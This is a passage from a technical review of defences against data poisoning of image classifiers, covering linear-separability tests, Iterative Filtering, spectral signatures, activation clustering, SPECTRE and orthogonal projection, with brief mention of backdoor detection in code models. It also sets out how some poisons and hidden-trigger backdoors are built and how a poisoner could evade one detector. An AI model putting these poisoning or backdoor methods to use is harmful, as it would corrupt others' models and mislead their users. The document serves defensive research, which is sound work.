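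The evidence on misses comes from a decent number of cases, but the evidence on false alarms comes from only three clean datasets, all of small photographs of everyday objects. These are very little evidence of how often the tests would flag clean data in general, and 0.7 is a sensible threshold only if other clean datasets behave like these.

### Clean datasets that a simple model can fit

The first test can also flag clean datasets that are easy to classify. It would flag MNIST, a standard teaching dataset of handwritten digits, because a linear model classifies roughly nine in ten of them correctly. It would also flag a medical dataset in which the healthy and the sick patients had been scanned on different machines. Although nobody had poisoned the medical data, a trainer would probably want to know about the second problem, since the model would have learned a shortcut.

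A more general problem comes from the number of dimensions. Suppose there are n images with d values each, and write them as the rows of an n × d matrix X. Let Y be an n × K matrix with a 1 in the column of each image's label and 0 elsewhere. If no image is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible only when n is at most d, then the weights

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

give XW = Y exactly. Every image gets a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for all the others, so a linear model can reach 100% training accuracy. The formula works for any Y, including labels assigned by rolling dice. A perfect linear fit is then no evidence of a poison at all.

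CIFAR-10 is well outside this regime, with about 16 images for every dimension. TinyImageNet has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, or about eight per dimension. But a colour photograph at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528 values. A clean collection of 10,000 such photographs is almost certain to be linearly separable, and the linear test would flag it if training ran for long enough. Even a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the usual 1,300 or so images per class, has fewer images than dimensions. The problem can persist when n exceeds d. With two classes and random labels, there is still about a one-half chance that a linear rule separates the images when there are twice as many images as dimensions.

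The two-layer network has far more capacity than the linear model. For CIFAR-10, its first layer alone has 9.4 million weights, enough to memorise 50,000 images. It fitted only 57.33% of the clean images, which must be due to how Zhu and colleagues trained it, most likely to their use of augmentation. On TinyImageNet it fitted only 7.24% of clean images while the linear model fitted 49.38%, even though a two-layer network can represent any linear model. The threshold therefore depends on the training procedure, and a trainer who changes the procedure needs to set it again.

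One remedy would be to score the simple model on held-out images from the same dataset. The model can't classify these by memorising training labels, but it can still use a class-wise pattern, which is just as visible in them as in the training images. The brightness test already uses held-out images, so it should be less affected, although Zhu and colleagues did not try it on a small set of large images.

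### How augmentation affects the tests

A trainer has to switch augmentation off for the linear test, because random crops and flips break linear separability. This is easy to forget when augmentation is part of the standard training code. The two-layer network still works with ordinary crops and flips, which is Zhu and colleagues' main reason for using it.

Stronger augmentation defeats the two-layer network as well. Zhu and colleagues combined random resized crops, flips, colour changes and random conversion to greyscale. The network then fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 27.28% of those with sample-wise error-minimising noise and 35.20% of those with sixteen coloured regions. No threshold would separate the first two. However, augmentation that stops a small network from learning the poison may also stop a large one, which would help in training.

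### Datasets that are only partly poisoned

A trainer who scrapes images from many places is unlikely to end up with a set that is 100% poisoned. Zhu and colleagues ran the −0.5 shift on CIFAR-10 at five poison ratios, where clean data score 49.08%:

| Poison | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0 | 86.24 | 77.53 | 65.92 | 53.07 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 85.38 | 75.18 | 62.07 | 53.44 |
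| Sixteen regions | 99.98 | 87.15 | 78.77 | 70.53 | 57.90 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 97.85 | 85.06 | 73.66 | 71.59 | 70.73 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 99.10 | 86.71 | 73.06 | 60.92 | 51.52 |

All five poisons stay above 0.7 down to a ratio of 60%. At 40% only two do, and at 20% only the sample-wise error-minimising noise does.

Most of this decline is arithmetic. The validation part contains the same mixture as the training part. If the network gets every poisoned validation image right, and clean ones at the usual 49.08%, its score at poison ratio r is

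r + (1 − r) × 0.4908

This formula gives scores of 90% at a poison ratio of 80%, 80% at 60%, 69% at 40% and 59% at 20%. The measured scores are mostly a few points lower. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.7 stops working below a poison ratio of about 41%. A lower threshold would help only if the trainer knew what a clean version of the dataset would score, and the trainer has no clean version. Only the 70.73% for sample-wise error-minimising noise at 20% clearly breaks the pattern, and there is no obvious explanation for it.

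The tests weaken at about the point where most poisons stop doing much harm. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, by Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), undefended training on partly poisoned CIFAR-10 gave an average clean test accuracy, across five poisons, of 91.78% when 60% of the images were poisoned and 87.47% when 80% were. Two newer poisons follow the same pattern. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that adding its poisoned images to clean ones changes accuracy only slightly. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that, at most ratios, adding its poisoned images to the clean ones improved accuracy by almost nothing over training on the clean ones alone.

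*Beyond Full Poisoning* offers an explanation. The poisoner wants a high loss on clean images, but a trainer who has some clean images is pushing the loss on images of exactly that kind down. The two goals collide, and the trainer's wins. The paper then describes a poison designed to avoid the collision:

1. Give the images that the poisoner controls random wrong labels, and train a network on them together with some clean images. This produces a deliberately bad network.
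2. Train a second network on the same images with their correct labels and small perturbations, again together with the clean images.
3. As training proceeds, adjust the perturbations so that the second network's parameters move towards those of the bad one.

The resulting poison lowers accuracy by more than 30% even when part of the data is clean, which none of the seven earlier methods in the paper's comparison did. However, the poisoner needs extra images similar to the trainer's clean ones.

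*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports another exception. Training on the full clean dataset gave 95.12% accuracy, and training on a clean half gave 91.16%. Adding the other half in poisoned form reduced accuracy to 69.68%, so a trainer who could find and delete the poisoned images would gain more than 21 percentage points.

A poison can also cover one class completely even when the overall ratio is low. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* includes an experiment that poisons only the bird images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the data. The network tends to assign clean images from a poisoned class to other classes, and it rarely assigns images from other classes to the poisoned one. In the face recognition experiment by Huang and colleagues, only 50 of more than 10,000 people had poisoned images. By the formula above, poisoning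 a tenth of the data would raise the brightness test's score by about five points, too little for a trainer to notice. Accuracy for each class would reveal more, but Zhu and colleagues report only totals.

### Spotting blurred images by their edges

*Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-image detector for class-specific blurring, which the brightness test misses. The blurred images tend to be dark along their borders, so the detector adds up the red, green and blue values separately along each of the four edges. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) then uses these twelve sums to decide whether the image is poisoned, with an accuracy above 85%.

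The trainer must first fit the classifier on clean and poisoned examples, so this test works only for a poison that somebody has already identified. The dark borders probably appear because the blurring treats everything outside the picture as black. If so, a poisoner could avoid them by repeating the outermost pixels instead.

### Iterative Filtering

Iterative Filtering, a method from Yu and colleagues, sorts a mixed dataset into poisoned and clean images without any examples known to be clean. It relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Yu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, trained a classifier on a random half of the mixture and tested it on the rest. For error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy on unseen poisoned images approached 100% within a handful of epochs, while accuracy on unseen clean images rose much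 more slowly.

This suggests stopping training early, then calling an image poisoned if the classifier gets it right and clean if it gets it wrong. But the classifier also learns from clean images and soon gets many of those right too. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second set of classes. In a dataset with C classes, an image with label y that the method judges clean gets the new label y + C, so the classifier has separate outputs for "cat" and "clean cat". As it learns to assign clean cats to the second output, it gets them wrong by their original label, and the method judges them clean.

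The full procedure is:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a new ResNet-18 with 2C outputs on one half, and stop early.
3. Run it on the other half. If an image still has its original label y and the network predicts something else, change the label to y + C.
4. Repeat with a new split and a new network, until a round changes the labels of no more than 2% of the dataset.
5. Once during the process, look for poisoned images that have ended up in the clean pile by mistake. Train a network with C outputs on the images still judged poisoned, and run it on those judged clean. If it predicts an image's original class, move that image back.
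6. At the end, treat images with original labels as poisoned and those with new labels as clean.

Step 5 works because a network trained almost entirely on poisoned images does badly on clean ones, so an image it classifies correctly probably carries the pattern.

The extra classes matter most. Averaged over poison ratios of 40%, 60% and 80%, removing them lowered the share of correctly sorted images from 94.3% to 85.3% for error-minimising noise, and from 94.8% to 88.0% for the one-pixel shortcut. The retrieval in step 5 helped much less, and at a poison ratio of 40% the method sorted more images correctly without it.

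### Error rates against Deep k-NN and TeCo

Yu and colleagues compared their method with two detectors developed for other kinds of poisoning. Deep k-NN removes an image if its nearest neighbours, based on features from a deep layer of a network, mostly have a different label. TeCo corrupts an image in various ways, such as with noise or blur, and checks whether the model's prediction changes at a similar severity for each, because backdoor triggers tend to survive some corruptions much better than others.

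The main measure is the half total error, the average of two error rates, for which guessing gives about 50%. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Method and poison | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Filtering, one-pixel shortcut | 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Iterative Filtering, error-minimising noise | 11.4 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Iterative Filtering, linearly separable synthetic patterns | 40.0 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
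| Iterative Filtering, robust error-minimising noise | 46.2 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Iterative Filtering, autoregressive | 49.0 | 41.5 | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Deep k-NN, mean of the five poisons | 44.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| TeCo, mean of the five poisons | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

TeCo does no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these perturbations, unlike backdoor triggers, do not have to change a prediction. Deep k-NN does somewhat better, but it looks for images whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels, and a poisoned cat image sits among other poisoned cat images with the same label.

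On CIFAR-100, Iterative Filtering's half total error for three poisons ranged from 27.7% to 49.8% at a ratio of 20%, and from 2.2% to 6.7% at 80%. The individual results average 14.2%, against 29.6% for Deep k-NN. The paper's table gives Iterative Filtering's average as 7.9%, but that is the figure for the ImageNet subset.

### How many poisoned images the method finds

The half total error makes Iterative Filtering look better at low poison ratios than it is. Yu and colleagues define the measure's two components as the usual false acceptance and false rejection rates, but the published numbers don't fit those definitions. For the autoregressive poison at 60%, the reported rates of 14.1% and 59.7% would mean that the method classified either 59% or 68% of images correctly, depending on which kind of image counts as positive, but the paper reports an accuracy of 40.8%.

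The numbers for Iterative Filtering do fit another reading, to within 0.3 of a percentage point in all 20 CIFAR-10 cases. On this reading, the first rate is the share of clean images in the pile judged poisoned, and the second is the share of poisoned images in the pile judged clean. The true error rates then follow from the poison ratio. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned images missed, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged:

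| Poison | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shortcut | 42 / 1 | 17 / 0 | 6 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 82 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 9 |
| Linearly separable synthetic patterns | 93 / 3 | 48 / 1 | 6 / 6 | 2 / 13 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 98 / 1 | 42 / 2 | 7 / 26 | 2 / 38 |
| Autoregressive | 98 / 2 | over 99 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 2 / 82 |

When 20% of the images are poisoned, the method misses most of the poisoned ones for every poison except the one-pixel shortcut, the only one of the five that is clearly class-wise. For three of the poisons, it classifies fewer than 80% of the images correctly, so labelling every image clean would be more accurate. When 60% or more of the images are poisoned, it works well on all but the robust and autoregressive poisons. With the autoregressive poison, it labels nearly all the images clean at 60% and nearly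 all of them poisoned at 80%.

Yu and colleagues did not run Iterative Filtering on a dataset with no poison. It would probably still flag some images, because even a briefly trained classifier classifies some clean images correctly. A trainer would do better to test the whole dataset first and use Iterative Filtering only if that test indicates poisoning.

### Cleaning only the flagged images

Once the trainer has a list of suspects, the obvious next step is to clean those and leave the rest alone. Yu and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. Clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five poisons, was:

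| Treatment | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.78 | 87.47 |
| Purify every image | 85.64 | 85.91 |
| Purify only the flagged images | 92.17 | 90.61 |

Purifying every image gave lower accuracy than purifying none, mainly because of the one-pixel shortcut. With that poison at 60%, accuracy was 91.76% without purification, 69.55% when the diffusion model purified every image, and 91.83% when it purified only the flagged images.

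The gain over no treatment is 0.4 points at a ratio of 60% and 3.1 points at 80%, so detection helps mostly when clean images are scarce. The autoregressive results also support the interpretation of the error rates above. At 60%, where the method flags almost nothing, purifying the flagged images gave 91.79%, close to the 91.68% without treatment. At 80%, where it flags almost everything, it gave 89.97%, close to the 89.70% from purifying every image. Finding the poisoned images would help much more against the newer poisons that do serious damage when half the dataset is clean, but Yu and colleagues did not test any.

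## Spectral signatures and why they miss a fully poisoned class

Iterative Filtering identifies poisoned images by how early a network learns them. An older family of methods, designed for backdoors, flags images whose features are unusual for their class. These methods can work very well when a small minority of a class is poisoned, but not when every image is, because the poisoned features are then normal for the class.

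The best known of them comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Their attacker takes pictures of planes, say, adds a small mark to each, labels them "bird" and slips them into the training set. The bird class then holds thousands of real birds and a few hundred marked planes. ("Spectral" refers here to the singular values of a matrix, not to the frequencies in an image.)

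### Scoring images along one direction

The method has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each class, run the images through the network and record the output of a late layer. This gives each image i a feature vector hᵢ.
3. Subtract the class's mean feature vector h̄ from each of them.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the centred features, which is the direction along which they vary most.
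5. Give each image the score ⟨hᵢ − h̄, v⟩².
6. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the trainer expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues prove that this can work if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be the most that either group varies in any direction. If ε is below one half and the group means μ_D (clean) and μ_W (poisoned) satisfy

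‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images short of it. Rarer poisons have to lie further away. At ε = 0.1 the means must be 7.7σ apart, and at ε = 0.05 they must be 11σ apart. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the method may also succeed at smaller distances.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to the 5,000 in a target class. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of their sixteen main runs. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the retrained network put only 2.0% of marked test images in the attacker's class, compared with 74.2% before the defence and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets",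 which made the clean images more varied.

Results on other datasets are weaker. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a different detector, reports that removing the top-scoring 15% of images caught less than half of the poisoned ones on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

The method needs learned features. When Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels, with augmentation off so that the mark stayed in place, the signal was too weak to detect. Two bird photographs differ from each other far more than a small mark changes either one. But the mark predicts the label almost perfectly, so training gives it a large effect on the later layers.

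### How the signal depends on the poisoned share

The proof by Tran and colleagues includes a formula for the covariance of a partly poisoned class, which they use only when less than half the class is poisoned. A class-wise poisoner usually changes the whole class, so the formula is extended below to cover poisoned shares up to 1. This extension is derived from the formula, not from experiments.

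Suppose that a fraction p of a class carries the perturbation, that the poisoner chose those images at random, and that the perturbation shifts each one's features by the same vector δ. The class mean then moves by pδ. After centring, the clean images lie around −pδ and the poisoned ones around (1 − p)δ. If Σ is the covariance of the clean features, the covariance of the whole class is

Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

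because (1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). The added term is largest at p = 1/2 and is zero at p = 1.

As an example, let δ have length 3 and let the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction. If v lines up with δ, the average scores are 1 + 9p² for clean images and 1 + 9(1 − p)² for poisoned ones:

| Poisoned share p | Variance added along δ | Average score, clean images | Average score, poisoned images |
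|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 9.12 |
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 6.06 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 6.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 9.12 | 1.02 |
| 1.00 | 0 | – | 1.00 |

The method fails well before the added variance disappears. When half the class is poisoned, the direction that separates poisoned from clean images is easiest to find, but the two groups lie equally far from the mean and get the same scores. When more than half is poisoned, the clean images are the outliers, so the trainer would remove them first.

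When the whole class is poisoned, the centred feature of each image is (hᵢ + δ) − (h̄ + δ) = hᵢ − h̄. Centring subtracts the shift δ that every image shares, so the scores are exactly those of the clean class. A trainer who removes the top-scoring 15% discards the images with the most unusual content, and the 85% that remain are all still poisoned.

The weak point of this derivation is its assumption that the shift is constant. An additive class-wise perturbation shifts every image by the same amount in pixel space, apart from clipping, but a deep network need not preserve this in its features. The pattern may change some images' features more than others', giving those images high scores. Removing them still wouldn't help, because the remaining images carry the pattern too. Any defence that only deletes images has this problem, however accurate its detector, because a fully poisoned class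 contains no clean images to keep.

Whether spectral signatures work depends on p, the poisoned share of a class, not on the poisoned share of the dataset. In the face recognition experiment by Huang and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of the people had protected photos, but those people's classes were fully poisoned. So p was 1 in the classes where the trainer would have needed the method.

### Checking the formula

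Statistics published by Tran and colleagues can be used to check the formula when p is small. In one experiment, adding marked planes to the bird class moved the mean feature vector by 6.194. If 500 of the 5,500 images were planes, as in the paper's main illustration, p is 1/11 and the planes' mean was 68.1 from the birds' mean. The formula then gives a top singular value of at least 1,453 for the centred features. The measured value was 1,613, up from 1,194 for birds alone. For marked cars in the cat class, the formula gives at least 1,722, and the measured value was 1,884, up from 1,017. In both cases the p(1 − p) term accounts for more than 80% of the squared singular value.

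*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tests a backdoor at higher shares of poisoned images, using CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The published values understate the method, because Tamang converted each score to a percentile within its class before comparing images from all classes. The top images of a clean class then rank as high as the top images of the poisoned one, and even a perfect detector falls short of 1. The last column corrects for this using the sizes of the classes, and estimates the AUROC within the poisoned class alone:

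| Dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | Published AUROC | Estimated AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 16% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 28% | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

Detection is excellent up to a poisoned share of one third but little better than guessing at one half, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked test images at that share. Tamang does not explain the failure, but the derivation predicts it for two groups at equal distances from the mean. The small excess over 0.5 may arise because the marked images came from nine different classes and so varied differently from the clean ones.

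This supports the formula well for shares up to one half, although the evidence comes from a backdoor with wrong labels, not a class-wise poison. Tamang did not test larger shares. A share of 75% would be a sharper test, because the derivation predicts an AUROC well below 0.5 there.

### The signal between classes

A trainer cannot detect the poison in a fully poisoned class by examining that class alone. The poison shifts the class mean, so the signal is in the differences between class means. If the mean of class j shifts by δ_j and that of class k by δ_k, the difference between them changes by δ_j − δ_k.

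This fits the evidence from linear models. The simple rule that Zhu and colleagues tested works on fully poisoned data because it compares each image with the patterns of all ten classes. Spectral signatures cannot make that comparison because they process one class at a time.

A trainer could try pooling the classes before centring. On CIFAR-10, each pattern would then be present in only a tenth of the images, as the method needs. For random ±ε noise, a pattern's squared length in pixel space is 3.02, so pooling adds a variance of about 0.09 × 3.02 = 0.27 along it. But cats also differ from trucks in clean data, and those differences contribute to the pooled covariance too. Even if the trainer found the direction of the cat pattern, the outliers along it would be the entire cat class. It makes more sense to remove the direction from the images by orthogonal projection than to discard the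 images.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also look for two groups within a class. They take the last hidden layer's output for each image, reduce it to ten dimensions and split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels.

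K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the trainer needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** A cluster is suspect if it holds less than the largest share that an attacker could have poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but some split 70/30, so a cap much above 30% would raise false alarms.
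- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. If they fit well, the smaller one is suspect, on the assumption that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the class.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The trainer removes a cluster, trains a new network without it and classifies the removed images. If the network assigns more of them to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is suspect. This was the most reliable rule in the paper's experiments.

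None of the three suits a fully poisoned class. All its images carry the same pattern, so k-means would split them by their natural variation, as it does in a clean class. Exclusionary reclassification would also mark either cluster as clean, because a network trained without that cluster would learn the pattern from the other cluster and give the removed images their usual label.

In a class that is only partly poisoned, exclusionary reclassification could even identify the wrong cluster as poisoned. It works on backdoors because a marked plane labelled "bird" still looks like a plane. A class-wise poison leaves the labels correct, so a network that has learned from clean cats will probably recognise the poisoned cats as cats, and they will pass the check. If the trainer removes the clean cats instead, the new network learns cats only from poisoned images and may well misclassify the clean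 ones, making them look suspect.

In Tamang's experiments, the size rule's results depended on its cap, which was 35%. On PneumoniaMNIST, with 28% of the target class poisoned, clustering flagged at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run and no clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with 50% poisoned, it flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of five runs. On entirely clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in two of five runs.

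### SPECTRE

The top singular vector may not point towards the poison even when the poisoned share is small. In the worked example, a share of 0.05 added a variance of 0.43 along δ. If the clean features have a variance of 0.1 along δ and 1 in the other directions, the total along δ is 0.53, so the top singular vector points in one of those other directions.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that real backdoors often lie in such low-variance directions. To counter this, they rescale the features so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, whitening divides the variance along δ by 0.1, raising it to 5.3 and making δ the top direction by a wide margin.

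The trainer doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE has to estimate their covariance from the mixture:

1. Project the class's features onto their top k singular vectors. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class and the features have 4,096 dimensions, too many for a reliable estimate without this step.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a robust method, which repeatedly discards points that distort the estimate.
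3. Whiten all the features with these estimates.
4. Score each image with a weighted sum of its squared projections that emphasises the directions of greatest remaining variance.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

SPECTRE chooses the k and the class to clean that give the largest average score after whitening. Step 2 must be robust because an ordinary covariance estimate includes the poison. Whitening with that estimate gives every direction the same variance, including the poison's, so the top direction becomes arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses this argument to construct cases in which filtering without robust whitening never lowers the share of poisoned examples.

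Hayase and colleagues compared the three detectors on a backdoor that changes a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which cluster held more of the poison.

| Poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success after spectral signatures (%) |
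|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 | 94 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 | 89 | 88 |
| 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 | 63 | 83 |

After SPECTRE, attack success was 0.1% or less in all three cases. With 125 poisoned images, the original spectral method made things worse by removing nearly 190 clean images and no poisoned ones, which raised the poisoned share of the class. But for some other pairs of classes, with the backdoor spread over three different pixels, SPECTRE removed at most one of 125 poisoned images.

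SPECTRE's robust estimation does not address class-wise poisoning, because it assumes that most of the class is clean. It takes the poisoned share as an input, and the poisoned images in these experiments never exceeded a tenth of the clean ones. If most of a class is poisoned, the robust estimate will describe the poisoned images and make the clean ones stand out. If the whole class is poisoned, there is again no second group to separate. SPECTRE also cleans only the class with the largest average score, whereas a class-wise poisoner usually changes every class.

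### Poisoned images with ordinary features

All three detectors work only if the poisoned images have unusual features, and an attacker can design images that don't. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) start with correctly labelled images of the target class. They change each pixel by at most 16/255 so that a network's features for the image come close to those of a source-class image with the trigger on it. The trigger never appears in the training data.

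Saha and colleagues then gave spectral signatures an easy version of the task by revealing which class was poisoned. For each of ten ImageNet class pairs, the target class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, and the method removed 135 of these 900. All 135 were clean in eight pairs, while 55 and 8 were poisoned in the other two. The method found 63 of the 1,000 poisoned images, whereas removing images at random would have found about 150. The poisoned images must therefore have tended to lie closer to the class mean than the clean ones. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to poor separation between poisoned and clean images.

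### Later uses in code models and federated learning

Researchers still use spectral signatures, mostly against backdoors. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual settings suit models that process code. They varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the network that supplies the features, and the percentage of examples removed. Testing 28 configurations against nine attacks took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics cards.

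Other settings worked better than the usual ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In those scenarios, the best settings lowered attack success by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. In one case, attack success stayed at 100% with the usual settings but fell to 4.29% with better ones. No configuration was best in every scenario, and the good ones differed between low and high poisoning rates.

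Le and colleagues found that recall, the share of poisoned examples removed, is a poor guide to how well the backdoor works after retraining. Much of the earlier evidence consists of recall figures, so it warrants caution. In the table from Hayase and colleagues, for example, removing 103 of 250 poisoned images lowered attack success by only about a percentage point.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses both spectral scores and clustering in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant's software splits every class into two clusters and flags the smaller one, along with any image whose spectral score is far above average. It trains a small generative network to imitate the flagged images rather than deleting them. The server later combines these generators and uses them to make the shared model forget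 the backdoor. This reduced attack success to as little as 3.88%, with accuracy above 91% on ordinary images, when up to 40% of participants were malicious.

The software uses clusters and spectral scores only to find examples of the trigger, so false alarms matter less than they would if it deleted images. The assumption that poisoned images are a minority of each class still applies, and it applies to each participant's data separately. A malicious participant could hold a class made up mostly of poisoned images even if such images were rare overall.

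### Guessing the poison ratio and losing clean images

Step 6 of the original method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which a trainer rarely knows. Guessing too low leaves poison in the training set, while guessing too high removes good data. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), a study of poisoned code-completion models, treats both spectral signatures and activation clustering as needing known poisoned examples to set their thresholds.

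Two of the newer papers don't explicitly guess the poisoned share, but their defences still work only when that share is small enough. Le and colleagues remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, and they chose 15% because it is 1.5 times the highest poisoning rate they tested. Wehbi and colleagues flag images whose scores are more than κ standard deviations above the class average. If a fraction p of the class is poisoned, the poisoned images' average score can be at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the class average, however far apart the poisoned and clean scores are. The poisoned average can therefore exceed the threshold only when p is below 1/(1 + κ²), which is 20% for κ = 2 and 10% for κ = 3.

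Even when the trainer correctly guesses the number of poisoned images, the original algorithm discards many clean ones. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class. The algorithm removes 750 images from every class, because the trainer doesn't know which one is poisoned. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean, or 14% of the original dataset. With 250 poisoned images, it removes at least 3,500 clean ones, or 7%. SPECTRE removes far fewer clean images because it filters only one class.

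Discarding clean images did little visible harm on CIFAR-10, where the retrained network was about as accurate as one trained on clean data. It could matter more for small datasets or unusual kinds of image. The method discards the clean images at the extremes of the class's main direction of variation, and these may be the only examples of a rare breed or an odd camera angle.

When class-wise poisons cover only part of each class, the fraction of images discarded rises quickly with the poisoned share, p. Removing 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned discards three quarters of a class at p = 1/2 and all of it at p = 2/3. Hayase and colleagues found that SPECTRE caught few additional poisoned images after it had removed as many images as were poisoned, so a trainer with a good estimate of that number could drop the factor of 1.5. That would keep more clean images when p is low. At p =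 1/2 it would still discard half of the class, and the scores of Tran and colleagues would be almost no help in choosing which half to keep.

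## Orthogonal projection step by step

Orthogonal projection keeps all the images and removes a small part of each, its component along the few directions that best predict the label. With an additive class-wise poison, those directions lie close to the perturbations. Unlike deleting images, the method can therefore help when every image in a class is poisoned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to show that class-wise perturbations do not protect data.

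### The algorithm

The trainer needs only the poisoned images and their labels:

1. Fit a logistic regression, which is a linear model trained with the cross-entropy loss, to the raw pixel values.
2. Write its K weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. For CIFAR-10, W has 3,072 rows and 10 columns.
3. Factor W into a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and R is a K × K upper triangular matrix.
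4. Replace every training image x with (I − QQᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Train the final network from scratch on the projected images, with the original labels.

In step 4, Qᵀx is a list of K numbers that measure how much of each direction the image contains. Multiplying Q by this list rebuilds the part of the image that lies along those directions, and the subtraction removes it.

Step 3 is needed because the weight vectors have different lengths and are usually not orthogonal. If two classes had the same weight vector, subtracting the component along each separately would subtract it twice, leaving it with the opposite sign. The QR factorisation avoids this by building the directions one at a time. It scales the first weight vector to length 1, subtracts from the second its component along the first, scales the remainder to length 1, and continues through all K vectors.

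A projected image has an inner product of zero with every weight vector, so the linear model used to find the pattern now gives all images the same scores. For CIFAR-10, the projection takes about 61,000 multiplications per image, thousands of times fewer than one pass through ResNet-18, and the trainer does it only once. Both the linear fit and the projection should come before any random crops and flips, which would misalign the pattern with the weights.

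### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that an image has three pixel values instead of 3,072, and that the trainer removes a single direction, q = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The perturbation is also q. (The pixel values below go outside the usual range to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The clean image is x = (2, 1, 3). Its component along q is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so the projection gives

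(2, 1, 3) − 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, −0.8, 0.6)

The poisoned image is x + q = (2, 1.6, 3.8). Its component along q is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 4, so the projection gives

(2, 1.6, 3.8) − 4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, −0.8, 0.6)

The two results are identical. An image with twice the perturbation, (2, 2.2, 4.6), also ends up at (2, −0.8, 0.6). The trainer therefore needs to know the perturbation's direction, but not its size or which images contain it.

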